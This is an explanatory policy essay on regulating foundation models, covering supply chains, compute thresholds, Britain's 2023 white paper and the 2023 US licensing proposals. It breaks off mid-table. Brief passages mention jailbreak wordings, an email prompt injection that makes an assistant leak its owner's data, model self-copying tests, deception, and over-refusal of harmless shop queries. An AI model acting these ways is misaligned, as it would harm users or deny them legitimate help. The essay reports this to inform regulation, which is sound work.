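# Regulating foundation models and large language models without blocking useful uses: proposals for central oversight and their trade-offs

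## Foundation models, their supply chain and the points where rules can apply

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is trained on very large amounts of data and can perform many different tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models also draft clinical letters, summarise contracts, write software and answer online shops' customers, often inside products that carry another company's name.

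Regulators usually oversee finished products in their own field, such as medicines or loans. This arrangement suits foundation models poorly because one model is used in products across many fields. Governments have therefore considered central oversight, in which one body supervises models for the whole economy. A rule at that level affects every use of the model, harmful or beneficial, so it may remove a danger from thousands of products at once but also keep a useful tool from people who would benefit. Much of the disagreement is about how much benefit a country should risk, and on what evidence.

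### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model trained mainly on text that processes and produces language and code. The AI Council, a committee that advised the British government, treated LLMs as one type of foundation model in a briefing note, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). It also noted that only a small number of large companies had the resources to build such models. A duty on developers therefore falls on far fewer firms than a duty on users.

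"General-purpose AI model" is the European Union's legal term for roughly the same thing. The AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, defines these models by what they can do: they must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into many other systems. Since nobody can measure generality directly, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

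A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so an unchanged model can lose that status as more capable ones appear. Legal terms for this group vary. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that "frontier model", the American "dual-use foundation model" and the European "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" are not synonyms, although all three are meant to cover the most advanced systems.

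Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that store what it learns. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them. Anyone can then run or change the model, and the developer cannot recall it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers send requests to the model over the internet.

### One model from data to withdrawal

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. Suppose a company trains an LLM that occasionally drops the word "not" when it shortens a text. One integrator, a business that builds someone else's model into its own product, uses the LLM in a tool that drafts discharge letters for a hospital. Another uses it in a tool that summarises leases for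 a law firm.

The developer first collects text from across the internet, removes duplicates and filters out harmful or private material. Only the developer and its data contractors know what data the model was trained on. Pre-training then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines that model with worked examples and with rewards for good answers. Defects can enter at this stage. For example, if the people rating summaries prefer short ones and read too fast to notice a missing "not", the model may learn to leave the word out. The developer holds the ratings, and nobody else can retrain the original model.

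Testing comes next. The developer can examine the model more closely than anyone else, so the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) makes developers responsible for the tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, and for passing on the necessary information. But the developer may not know about the discharge letters or the leases, and its tests may include neither.

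How a model is released determines how many users a later fix reaches. A developer that provides its model over the internet can correct it for all customers at once. If the weights are public, the developer can only publish a corrected version, which users may not adopt. However, public weights also allow a skilled integrator to retrain its own copy without waiting for the developer.

Each integrator adds its own layer, which can include a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), reference documents, filters and sometimes further training. It knows its customers and its own additions but very little about the layers beneath. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in LLMs, describes how several organisations in a chain can each add a system prompt but see only their own, so none of them can tell which prompt or combination of prompts made an output biased. The source of a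 missing "not" would be just as hard to trace. The integrator of a closed model can add a check that compares each summary with its source, but it cannot remove the defect from the model.

A summary at the hospital turns "should not take ibuprofen" into "should take ibuprofen", and one at the law firm turns a ban on subletting into permission. The hospital and the firm are deployers, organisations that use an AI product in their own work, and only they have both the original record and the faulty summary. They can read every output carefully or stop using the tool, but neither has any reason to hear about the other's errors.

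The developer learns of the problem only if a complaint passes from deployer to integrator to developer and someone notices that a clinical complaint and a legal one have the same cause. The repair then passes back down the chain and brings its own risks. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, point out that an update to a base model can introduce new errors into a product without the deployer's knowledge, and that the deployer may be unable to reverse it. Withdrawing a model is more disruptive than repairing it. A developer can switch off a closed model, but every product built on it then needs a replacement model, new tests and sometimes new engineering. If the model is open-weight, existing copies keep running after the developer withdraws it.

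### Why governments look at the whole life cycle

The simplest reason to apply rules to the developer of a foundation model is that a single defect can spread to many products. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) states that improvements or defects in a foundation model "could quickly affect all adapted products". Because improvements spread too, a repair made early by the developer is worth more than the same effort spent separately in each product.

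Integrators and deployers also cannot inspect what they buy. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) attributes the term "accountability horizon" to Cobbe and colleagues. It describes how a firm sees little of the chain beyond the companies it contracts with. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons a user may not know of a risk. A supplier may know of the risk and not disclose it, probably for commercial reasons. The supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from interactions between several suppliers' components and appear only in use. A duty to disclose helps only where somebody already knows of the risk; the other cases call for testing and for monitoring after release.

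There are also gaps between regulators. In the example, a health regulator might examine the hospital's tool and a legal regulator might examine the law firm's conduct, but neither would have the model itself in its remit. The UK government accepted that LLMs were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, but at the time it chose to monitor them rather than legislate.

This leaves open who should pay for a failure. The UK government wanted to give responsibility to whoever is best able to identify and reduce a risk. It worried that holding businesses liable when they merely use AI could discourage adoption, and that making developers too responsible for other people's uses would hamper innovation. In the case of the missing "not", this test suggests that the developer is responsible for the defect and the hospital for sending out a letter that no one had read.

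### What a rule can attach to

A rule can attach to the model, the developer, the use or the outcome.

Model-based rules apply to models with a particular property, most often a certain amount of training computation. Defenders say these rules burden a few developers and leave users free. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), doubt that a model's properties are the right trigger, because risk also depends on the software around a model and on how several models work together. Some dangers have nothing to do with the model, such as the theft of a valuable training method from a badly guarded company.

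One proposal would attach the rules to the developer, as much American financial regulation does with banks and insurers. The rules might apply, for example, to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI. They could cover security, staff vetting and models that the company uses only internally, while sparing small firms. Their weakness is that a firm spending far less might offer a model that is not far behind the leading ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have produced highly capable models through distillation, in which a model is trained further on examples from a leading one, using as few as 1,000 examples.

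Rules on use apply to AI in areas such as medical advice or hiring, regardless of the underlying model. They can be strict where mistakes are grave and light elsewhere. They take effect too late to prevent properties that training builds into the model and that users cannot detect, such as a tendency to deceive. They also cover many more people than rules on developers do. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or services. They argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that a company might have had to write an assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media. Tighter drafting could fix the definition, but the rules would still cover a large number of businesses.

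Rules on the outcome apply after harm has occurred. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to the makers of defective components and software. Under such rules, legislators don't have to foresee every use, and careful firms keep their freedom. But the injured person still has to connect the harm to a defect in a particular component, which may be the hardest part in a long supply chain. Contracts make matters worse for firms in the middle of the chain because, as Hopkins and colleagues note, model providers can impose non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility.

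Laws can combine these targets, for instance by using a property of the model to decide which developers owe duties about their whole operation.

### Degrees of central oversight

Whatever a rule attaches to, the central body behind it can have more or less power. In rising order, it can:

- **Coordinate regulators.** It settles who covers what and helps existing authorities to issue joint guidance. Developers owe it nothing.
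- **Monitor risks.** It keeps a register of risks across the economy and looks for those that no regulator covers, relying on what others choose to tell it.
- **Demand information.** Developers must report certain facts, such as the scale of a training run, the results of their tests or serious incidents.
- **Test models.** The body or an examiner it trusts examines the model directly. If this happens before the model becomes available, it is pre-release testing.
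- **Approve or stop a model.** Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a model without prior official approval. A milder version lets the developer go ahead unless the authority objects.

A regulator with more power does not automatically know more. A coordinator could spot the missing "not" if the health and legal regulators compared complaints. Under a reporting duty, the developer would report the error only if it already knew about it, and testers would find it only if they thought to look for it. The power to refuse approval gives a regulator more leverage over the developer, but its decisions can be no more reliable than the tests they are based on.

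### Estimating training computation

Lawmakers who want to cover only the largest models need a number that they can check. The usual choice is a compute threshold, a quantity of training computation above which a duty applies. For most LLMs of conventional design a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

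Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24, operations. A model with 400 billion parameters takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations on the same data. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 falls between the two, and a model trained on this data would cross it at about 111 billion parameters.

A developer can also estimate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If a modern chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half of that, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or about 23 days on 10,000 chips. The European Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30 per cent. An error of that size would not move either of the two models above across the 10^25 threshold, but it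 could move one with 111 billion parameters.

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that computation is an attractive measure because it is fairly easy to define and verify, tracks capability closely among models of the same type, and costs enough to exempt small developers automatically. Caputo (2025) adds that authorities could roughly predict a model's abilities from its inputs and prepare in advance, but sees growing evidence that the period in which larger pre-training runs drove progress is ending. One example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that worked through problems step by step before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics while almost certainly staying below 10^26 operations, the threshold then under debate in California. Distillation creates another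 gap because the Commission does not count the computation that went into the larger "parent" model.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 operations by April 2025, and two had passed 10^26. Such a threshold is a poor measure of danger because it misses some capable small models and covers large ones that left the frontier long ago, but regulators can reasonably use it to decide which developers to question first.

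### How rules can suppress useful AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait.

Fixed compliance costs burden small firms most. If documentation costs €500,000 a year regardless of sales, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns €1 billion and 25 per cent for one that earns €2 million. The smaller company may drop the product or never start developing it.

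When a review delays a model's release, users go without its benefits. Such delays matter a lot in this field because developers replace their models within months, so a long review can take up much of a model's useful life.

Legal uncertainty can stop a project that the law would have allowed, because a cautious hospital or bank will not pay to find out whether it is legal. Developers can also face uncertainty and delay together. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, says that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If so, developers cannot plan for the decision or prepare to meet the criteria. A lack of rules may have a similar effect. British businesses told the UK government that the absence of common AI rules created uncertainty and could stifle innovation.

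A developer may also withdraw from a market, or launch there late, when the expected revenue does not cover the cost and legal risk. Everyone in that country must then go without the model or wait for it, including people whose uses had raised no concerns.

Finally, a developer that fears blame for what its users do can train its model to refuse more requests, some of which will be harmless. Hopkins and colleagues describe a shop whose chatbot will not discuss cleaning products or BB guns, both of which the shop sells, because the model provider's safety settings block those topics. Such refusals can happen without regulation, but a rule that penalizes harmful answers and not needless refusals would push developers to make their models refuse more.

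## Britain's 2023 white paper: monitor centrally and wait

On 29 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the UK government published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. White papers set out government policy for consultation, often before legislation, but this one proposed no new law. Existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields, central government officials would watch for risks that no regulator covered, and the government would take no specific action on foundation models until it knew more.

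The white paper's plan used only the two weakest powers a central body can have, coordination and monitoring. It therefore shows what central oversight looks like when developers have no obligations to the central body. It also contains the fullest official version of the argument that acting early on general-purpose models does more harm than good.

### Principles without a statute

The government asked regulators to apply five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision. The principles had no legal force and created no new rights. Ministers also ruled out a new AI regulator, which they thought would "introduce complexity and confusion" and conflict with Britain's existing expert regulators.

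The white paper illustrated the plan with a fictional recruitment company that uses AI to shortlist job applicants. The regulators for equality, data protection and employment agencies would issue joint guidance on what to tell applicants, how to look for bias and how a rejected applicant could complain. The guidance would all be for the recruitment company. If the bias came from an LLM the company had bought, the guidance might help it ask the developer better questions, but the developer would not have to answer.

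The white paper relied on sector regulators because the same technique carries different risks in different uses. A chatbot for an online clothes shop does not need the rules that a similar chatbot needs in medical diagnosis. Regulators also told the government that a risk assessment should count what is lost by not using AI, which can be a great deal in health care and heavy industry. A regulator that knows its sector can weigh that loss against the risks of using AI.

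The white paper's weak point was enforcement. A regulator that tried to enforce a principle beyond its existing powers could be challenged in court, and some regulators said they lacked the statutory basis even to consider the principles. The government therefore expected, "when parliamentary time allows", to introduce a duty for regulators to have due regard to the principles. A regulator would only have to show that it had taken each principle into account, and could still conclude that its sector needed no action. Ministers also kept the option of dropping the duty if monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles without it.

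### The central functions

A 2022 policy paper had proposed only a small layer of coordination. Many of the more than 130 organisations and people who responded wanted more coordination, and Box 3.1 of the white paper lists seven central functions.

| Function | What officials would do | Why the government wanted it at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and evaluation | Collect data from industry, regulators and the public; measure whether the framework reduces risk and supports innovation; advise ministers on changes | No single regulator can judge whether the whole regime works |
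| Coherent implementation | Write guidance for regulators; find gaps in their remits, powers and skills; resolve conflicting readings of the principles | Conflicts and gaps show up only when someone compares all the regulators |
| Cross-sector risk assessment | Keep a register of AI risks across the economy; rank them; settle who is responsible for each | Some risks have no obvious home and could fall between regulators |
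| Support for innovators | Help firms that face several regulators; run a sandbox, in which firms try out products with regulators' help | Lessons from the trials would feed directly into the framework |
| Education and awareness | Guide businesses through the rules; inform the public | Useful guidance has to cover every regulator's rules |
| Horizon scanning | Look for new trends and opportunities with researchers and industry | Many trends cut across sectors |
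| International interoperability | Compare British principles with foreign rules and standards | Trade depends on how the whole British framework fits with others |

The risk assessment mattered most for foundation models. Officials were to consider risks ranging from everyday failures to "high impact but low probability" events, including biological weapons and threats to human existence. They were to rank these risks rather than remove them all, because the government accepted that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk".

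However, the register would depend on what others reported. The legal regulator might never hear of the lease summaries that left out "not". According to a footnote in the white paper, legal regulators oversee only six kinds of legal work, so an AI system could write wills or contracts without their supervision. If officials did connect the lease summaries with the hospital's faulty letters, they could propose changing a regulator's remit, but they could not make the developer hand over its test results.

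The timetable was slow for a plan that relied on monitoring. The government promised to issue the principles within six months and to publish a design for the evaluation system, with any thresholds for further intervention, within a year. It expected to take twelve months or more to deliver the first version of all the functions, a draft risk register and the first evaluation report. In March 2023, the government had not yet built the system it was relying on for evidence. By February 2024, it had set up a central function with a cross-sector risk team.

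### Who should answer for a faulty model

The government's test is that responsibility should rest with whoever can best identify and reduce a risk, so different parties would be responsible for different faults in the same product.

Suppose 1,000 integrators build on the LLM that drops "not". The developer could find the fault with a £200,000 test. Each integrator could run a weaker test from outside for £5,000, or £5 million in all. The developer should be responsible because it can do the job better at a twenty-fifth of the cost. Now suppose the model is sound, but an integrator instructs it to keep summaries under 50 words and the tool leaves out doses to fit. The developer has never seen those instructions, so the integrator should be responsible. If the integrator warned the hospital to check every letter and nobody did, much of the responsibility moves to the hospital. A sensible rule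 would assign responsibility according to where in the supply chain the fault occurred, but someone would then have to prove which fault caused the harm, and the white paper acknowledges that these chains are often complex and opaque.

The best part of the government's case was its concern about liability. Ministers feared that misplaced liability would deter businesses from using AI or, if it fell too heavily on developers, hamper innovation. They did not explain how developers' liability would hamper innovation, but the mechanism can be inferred. A developer sells the same model to a poet and a hospital, and usually cannot tell what either does with it. If it is liable for every use, it can raise the price for everyone, in which case the poet overpays. It can also forbid medical use or train the model to refuse medical questions, in which case the hospital goes without.

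The government declined to specify how much responsibility would be excessive. Data protection law already distinguishes controllers from processors, and product safety law distinguishes producers from distributors, but ministers said it was unclear how such roles applied to AI supply chains and "too soon to make decisions about liability".

The white paper concedes that it is unclear how tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, would apply to AI products. While the government waits, contracts therefore largely determine who bears a loss. Model providers can impose terms that disclaim responsibility, so the loss tends to stay with integrators and deployers, the outcome that ministers feared would deter adoption. The UKRI TAS Hub's *AI Regulation Proposals*, a consultation response from a British research programme on autonomous systems, argued instead that responsibility for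 AI's outcomes must be settled before adoption. It proposed that the parties share responsibility and pool the risk.

The government offered technical standards and assurance techniques, such as audits, impact assessments and performance tests, instead of a liability rule. A few developers supply many businesses that cannot inspect what they buy. If a model meets a recognised standard, or an outside auditor has examined it, the buyer has some evidence to rely on. Regulators would first encourage general standards for managing risk, then standards for particular problems such as bias, and finally standards for their own sectors.

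This could work well where buyers have bargaining power. A large bank can refuse a model that has not been audited, but a small integrator with two or three possible suppliers probably cannot. The government was also relying on voluntary tools to do what no law or regulator was doing, and several of the standards it listed were still in draft.

### Large language models and the reporting idea

A case study in the white paper applies this approach to LLMs. Regulators could issue guidance for those who develop and deploy them, for example on telling users they are dealing with AI or disclosing what data the models were trained on. But since LLMs probably fell within no single regulator's remit, the main response would be central monitoring. The white paper called specific regulatory action on foundation models "premature" because it would risk stifling innovation, preventing adoption and distorting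 Britain's AI industry.

In the same case study, the government suggested that it could monitor how much computation developers use for training, which it called "much easier to assess and govern" than data or talent. It added that a new law might require developers to report their largest models. Ministers did not say how large a model would have to be, and they asked the public whether the idea was useful. The UKRI TAS Hub agreed that it might be.

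The white paper credits evidence that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, gave to a government review of Britain's computing needs. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Joint response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, CLTR responded to that review jointly with two research centres and OpenAI. If that response is the evidence the white paper credits, OpenAI, a leading developer, also signed it.

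Developers could easily have complied with such a duty, since they know how much computation they have bought. The government would have learned who was training large models and when, but not what the models could do or where integrators were using them. The government also recognised that it could learn less from computation about who has access to powerful models if developers released more of them openly. Even so, officials would have had a list of developers to question. Such a list seems unlikely to have stifled innovation, and the white paper gives no reason for delaying this duty in particular.

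### The argument against haste

Ministers supported waiting by citing a review of technology regulation by Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's Chief Scientific Adviser. They wrote that the review had highlighted that "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation".

The review is weaker support than this suggests. The UK Government's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023) says that regulating too early is the greater risk, but presents this as "the industry view". In a letter to the Chancellor a month earlier, also titled *Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, Vallance (2023) warned that restrictive rules can hinder a young technology if they come too early, but that regulators who fall behind also slow the arrival of new products and undermine trust in them. Vallance advised regulating applications that are close to market,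 and by March 2023 LLMs were already on the market. The UK Government's *Closing the gap*, a report from its advisers on the Regulatory Horizons Council, also warned of risks in regulating too early and too late.

The government's argument does not depend on Vallance, though. It has four premises:

1. Knowledge is poor. Researchers do not agree on how foundation models work, what they can do or what risks they pose, so nobody can yet write good rules for them.
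2. Risk depends on use. One model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, so regulators who know the products should decide.
3. Misplaced liability deters. If the law makes the wrong firm responsible, businesses will adopt less AI or developers will build less.
4. Parliament can act later. If monitoring reveals a problem, Britain can legislate quickly and precisely.

The white paper concludes that the government should monitor now and leave specific rules for later. This also depends on the assumption that waiting will do little irreversible harm.

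It is hard to dispute that knowledge of foundation models was poor. That is a good reason not to tell developers how to build their models, but it doesn't justify failing to ask what they are building, because a reporting duty would reduce the ignorance used to justify delay. That ignorance was not about to end, because developers replace their models within months, and researchers who come to understand one generation soon have to study another. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience later argued similarly that most of the questions the government wanted to answer before legislating would never be answered in full, so ministers should say what a "good enough" answer would be.

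Many risks do depend on how a model is used. A witness told the UK Parliament that using an LLM to write poetry differs from using it to recommend medical treatment, and that existing law already applies to both. The claim is most convincing in finance, because banks have strong regulators and rules for managing the risks of the models they use. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reports that respondents to its discussion paper on AI considered firms' existing governance structures sufficient, although firms that would bear the cost of new rules have an incentive to think so.

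But some dangers arise before anyone builds a product. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), its response to the white paper, sorts risks by when they arise in a model's life cycle. A model may acquire dangerous capabilities during development. It may then spread to people who misuse it, including criminals, whom no sector regulator supervises. Careless deployment in critical services can cause accidents, and wide adoption can disrupt jobs and politics. Sector regulators are well placed to prevent the accidents but much less able to deal with the other risks. Even in finance, each bank has to satisfy itself about a model that it did not train. When a parliamentarian asked about independent testing of general-purpose models in that sector, the Treasury minister Lord Livermore, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed to financial firms' own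 duties.

The premise about liability is true almost by definition, since it concerns "inappropriate" allocation and "too much" responsibility. It is a reason to draw the line between developer, integrator and deployer carefully, but it does not show that delay is better than a reasonable attempt. In fact, some of those who responded to the government in 2022 suggested that targeting foundation models, where appropriate, would increase innovation and competition by relieving smaller companies of liability.

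Parliament can legislate whenever it likes, but it may not do so in time. Even the mild duty on regulators had to wait for a gap in the parliamentary timetable. The government had not said what evidence would make it act, so any future minister could decide that it was too early. And if Parliament can fill a gap in the law quickly, it can also fix a bad rule quickly, which makes early rules less dangerous than ministers feared. The best reply is that a company that leaves because of a bad rule may not come back when Parliament repeals it. That is a good objection to licensing or heavy liability, but a very weak one to a duty to report.

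### The Collingridge dilemma

The assumption that waiting does little lasting harm has long been debated. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

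The white paper relies on the first half of this dilemma, that early rules are written before the risks are understood, but neglects the second, that a technology is harder to control once it is widely used. The second problem is unusually serious for foundation models, because withdrawing a widely used model disrupts thousands of products and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

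Late regulation has worked better in the past than the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over 40 years of environmental and safety rules, finds that regulators usually start late and then catch up. Governments began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. It helped that many new technologies did harm in familiar ways, such as through known pollutants, and that the damage was not sudden or irreversible. The harms from foundation models are only partly familiar. Drafting errors and fraud are old problems, but the article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest things to manage, and that description fits an LLM.

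The article also explains why nuclear power and aviation became safer than many people expected. Nobody could calculate the risks of such complex systems exactly. But the risks were concentrated in fairly few facilities with competent operators, so engineers could build in several layers of protection and pass on the lessons of small failures. Training a frontier model is similarly concentrated, although its use is spread across the economy. This suggests that a model is easiest to control at the developer before release, since nobody can control all the copies after an open release.

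Collingridge's dilemma favours only certain kinds of early regulation, because laws can also become entrenched once companies have built compliance departments around them. Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies whose faults people can correct, rather than rely on better prediction. Later work has taken up this idea, but Genus and Stirling find that it undervalues his other remedies, which include keeping several options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment. For foundation models, these remedies would favour reporting duties, testing capacity and the ability to switch between suppliers over a detailed code of conduct. A government that followed Collingridge's advice in 2023 could have delayed most rules for developers, but would have had no reason to delay gathering information about what they were doing.

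### The critics of 2023

The most cautious critics wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Carnegie UK (2024), a charitable foundation, argued in its response to the consultation that events had already overtaken the white paper. It urged a long-term approach based on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to guard against serious harm. The counterargument is that precaution also harms people. Patients are worse off when a rule keeps a useful tool out of their hospital, though nobody will trace the harm to the rule. Precaution makes most sense for dangers that would be catastrophic or permanent, and many uses of foundation models pose no such danger.

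The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was closer to the government's position. It had agreed in 2022 that a context-driven approach had many advantages, and in 2023 it welcomed the central risk function. It wanted that function to follow the "three lines of defence" model, which separates those who own a risk, those who oversee them and those who audit both. But it thought mandatory technical standards and best practice for everyone who develops, deploys or uses foundation models were "necessary now", along with preparatory work on regulating frontier models.

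The best argument against CLTR's compulsory standard is that a good standard needs knowledge that was scarce in 2023. The standard would probably have copied the leading companies' practices and required competitors to adopt them to enter the market. CLTR's other main proposal, a voluntary pilot, avoids this problem. Leading developers would have shared the results of capability tests and their use of computation with the government. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, worked out a similar scheme for a few new models that were especially general or used especially large amounts of computation. Such a pilot would have cost little and needed no legislation, but a developer with something to hide could have declined to take part.

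The government's own advisers also wanted it to learn about foundation models faster. In April 2023 the AI Council called for a national "proving ground" to test what the models could and could not do before deployment. Ministers could fairly reply that they had already announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to build British expertise, so the government could pursue testing while holding off on legislation.

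Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar at the University of Bristol, rejected the devolved approach itself. In *What's the rush* (Sanchez-Graells, 2023) and other posts on the same blog, he argued that the government was trying to lead the world in AI regulation "without doing anything much at all". He warned that without new institutions or rules, risks that no existing regulator covered would remain uncovered, especially in public services, many of which have no regulator for their use of AI. Relying on standards would give regulatory power to the private bodies that write them. Much of the new money was going to the £100 million Taskforce and to research, while the regulators who had to carry out the plan were short of resources.

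Sanchez-Graells and four Bristol colleagues added in their submission, *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper*, that the government had not mapped the powers its regulators already held, so nobody could tell whether the existing regime covered the risks. The central functions had important tasks but no settled institution, budget or lines of accountability.

Defenders of the sector-led approach made a good case for it in the areas they knew. UK Finance's *AI Whitepaper* (2023), the banking industry's response, argued that regulators' guidance fits each sector better than one law for all AI and adapts faster than an Act of Parliament. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, agreed that the approach could produce rules suited to their context, but had reservations about central government's direction. The Alan Turing Institute's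 *ATI response to large language models inquiry* (2023) recommended keeping the approach and clarifying the centre's role.

These replies are convincing for a bank's credit model, which has a well-staffed regulator, but much less so for the LLM it is built on, which has no regulator. The shortage of expertise also counts against the devolved approach. The government had found gaps in AI skills at many regulators, mainly because they could not recruit from a small pool of specialists, and it was considering a shared team of experts. A single AI regulator would have had to recruit from the same pool, but it would have needed only one such team, and its remit would have included foundation models.

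## Approval before release: the licensing proposals of 2023 and China's filing system

In May 2023, while the British government was consulting on its plan to monitor and wait, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the United States Senate to license the AI industry. A licence requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough before release, whereas Britain's plan left officials to find the problems themselves. The American proposals of 2023 did not become law, but China has required something close to a licence for public chatbots since August 2023.

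### The case made in Washington

Altman proposed a three-part plan to the senators, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether they can copy themselves onto other computers. Independent experts would check the results.

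Altman wanted licences only for any future systems much more capable than the models of the time, and he wanted small companies, researchers and open-source projects to continue working under lighter rules. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which systems needed a licence, but he preferred to base the decision on what a system could do, such as help create new biological agents.

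Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, wanted a review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines. A developer planning to reach 100 million people would have to show outside scientists that the benefits outweighed the harms. The regulator would have a harder job than under Altman's plan, because it would have to judge a model's benefits as well as its dangers. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses, although she accepted that some tools might need a licence.

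That September, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, its leading Republican, published an outline for a law, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023, copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). It proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To qualify, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting incidents. People harmed by AI could also sue.

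The senators went further than Altman by giving GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, as an example of a model that would need a licence. They did not specify which test results would lead to a refusal.

### Three problems that rules on use leave unsolved

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made the fullest argument for licensing. Its 24 contributors worked at universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They focused on foundation models that could become capable enough to endanger public safety, and argued that three problems make rules on use insufficient.

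The first problem is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, seemed to arrive suddenly. Other researchers dispute these jumps. Even without them, users can give a finished model new abilities by asking it to reason step by step, connecting it to a search engine or training it further on specialised data. A test at release can easily miss an ability that users discover a year later.

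Preventing misuse of released models is also hard. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading it send out its owner's private data. Harmful requests often look the same as harmless ones, since the same persuasive text can serve as an advertisement or as propaganda. Anderljung and colleagues concede that nearly all attempts to stop bad uses "also hinder positive uses".

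Finally, the abilities of leading models spread beyond their developers. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of its model LLaMA on application, and within about a week users had posted them online. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 training LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to imitate ChatGPT. Later research suggests that such copies fall short of the original, so the leak is better evidence that abilities spread.

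Anderljung and colleagues wanted oversight to begin during development for two reasons. A health regulator can supervise a hospital, but it can't supervise a criminal who has downloaded a model's weights. Thieves can also steal a model before its developer releases it.

### What developers would have to do

Under the proposed standards, a developer would test its model for dangerous abilities and for controllability, or how reliably it does what its developer or user intends. Outside experts would also examine the model, with enough access and time to do so properly. These assessments would count only the danger the model adds, so repeating weapon instructions that anyone can already find in a library would add little. The results would determine how the developer could release the model.

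| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | Releases it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that can digest the scientific literature but has no new ideas | Monitors it closely, perhaps for 12 months, and keeps the weights from high-risk parties |
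| Some severe risks and some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them | Releases it with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers |
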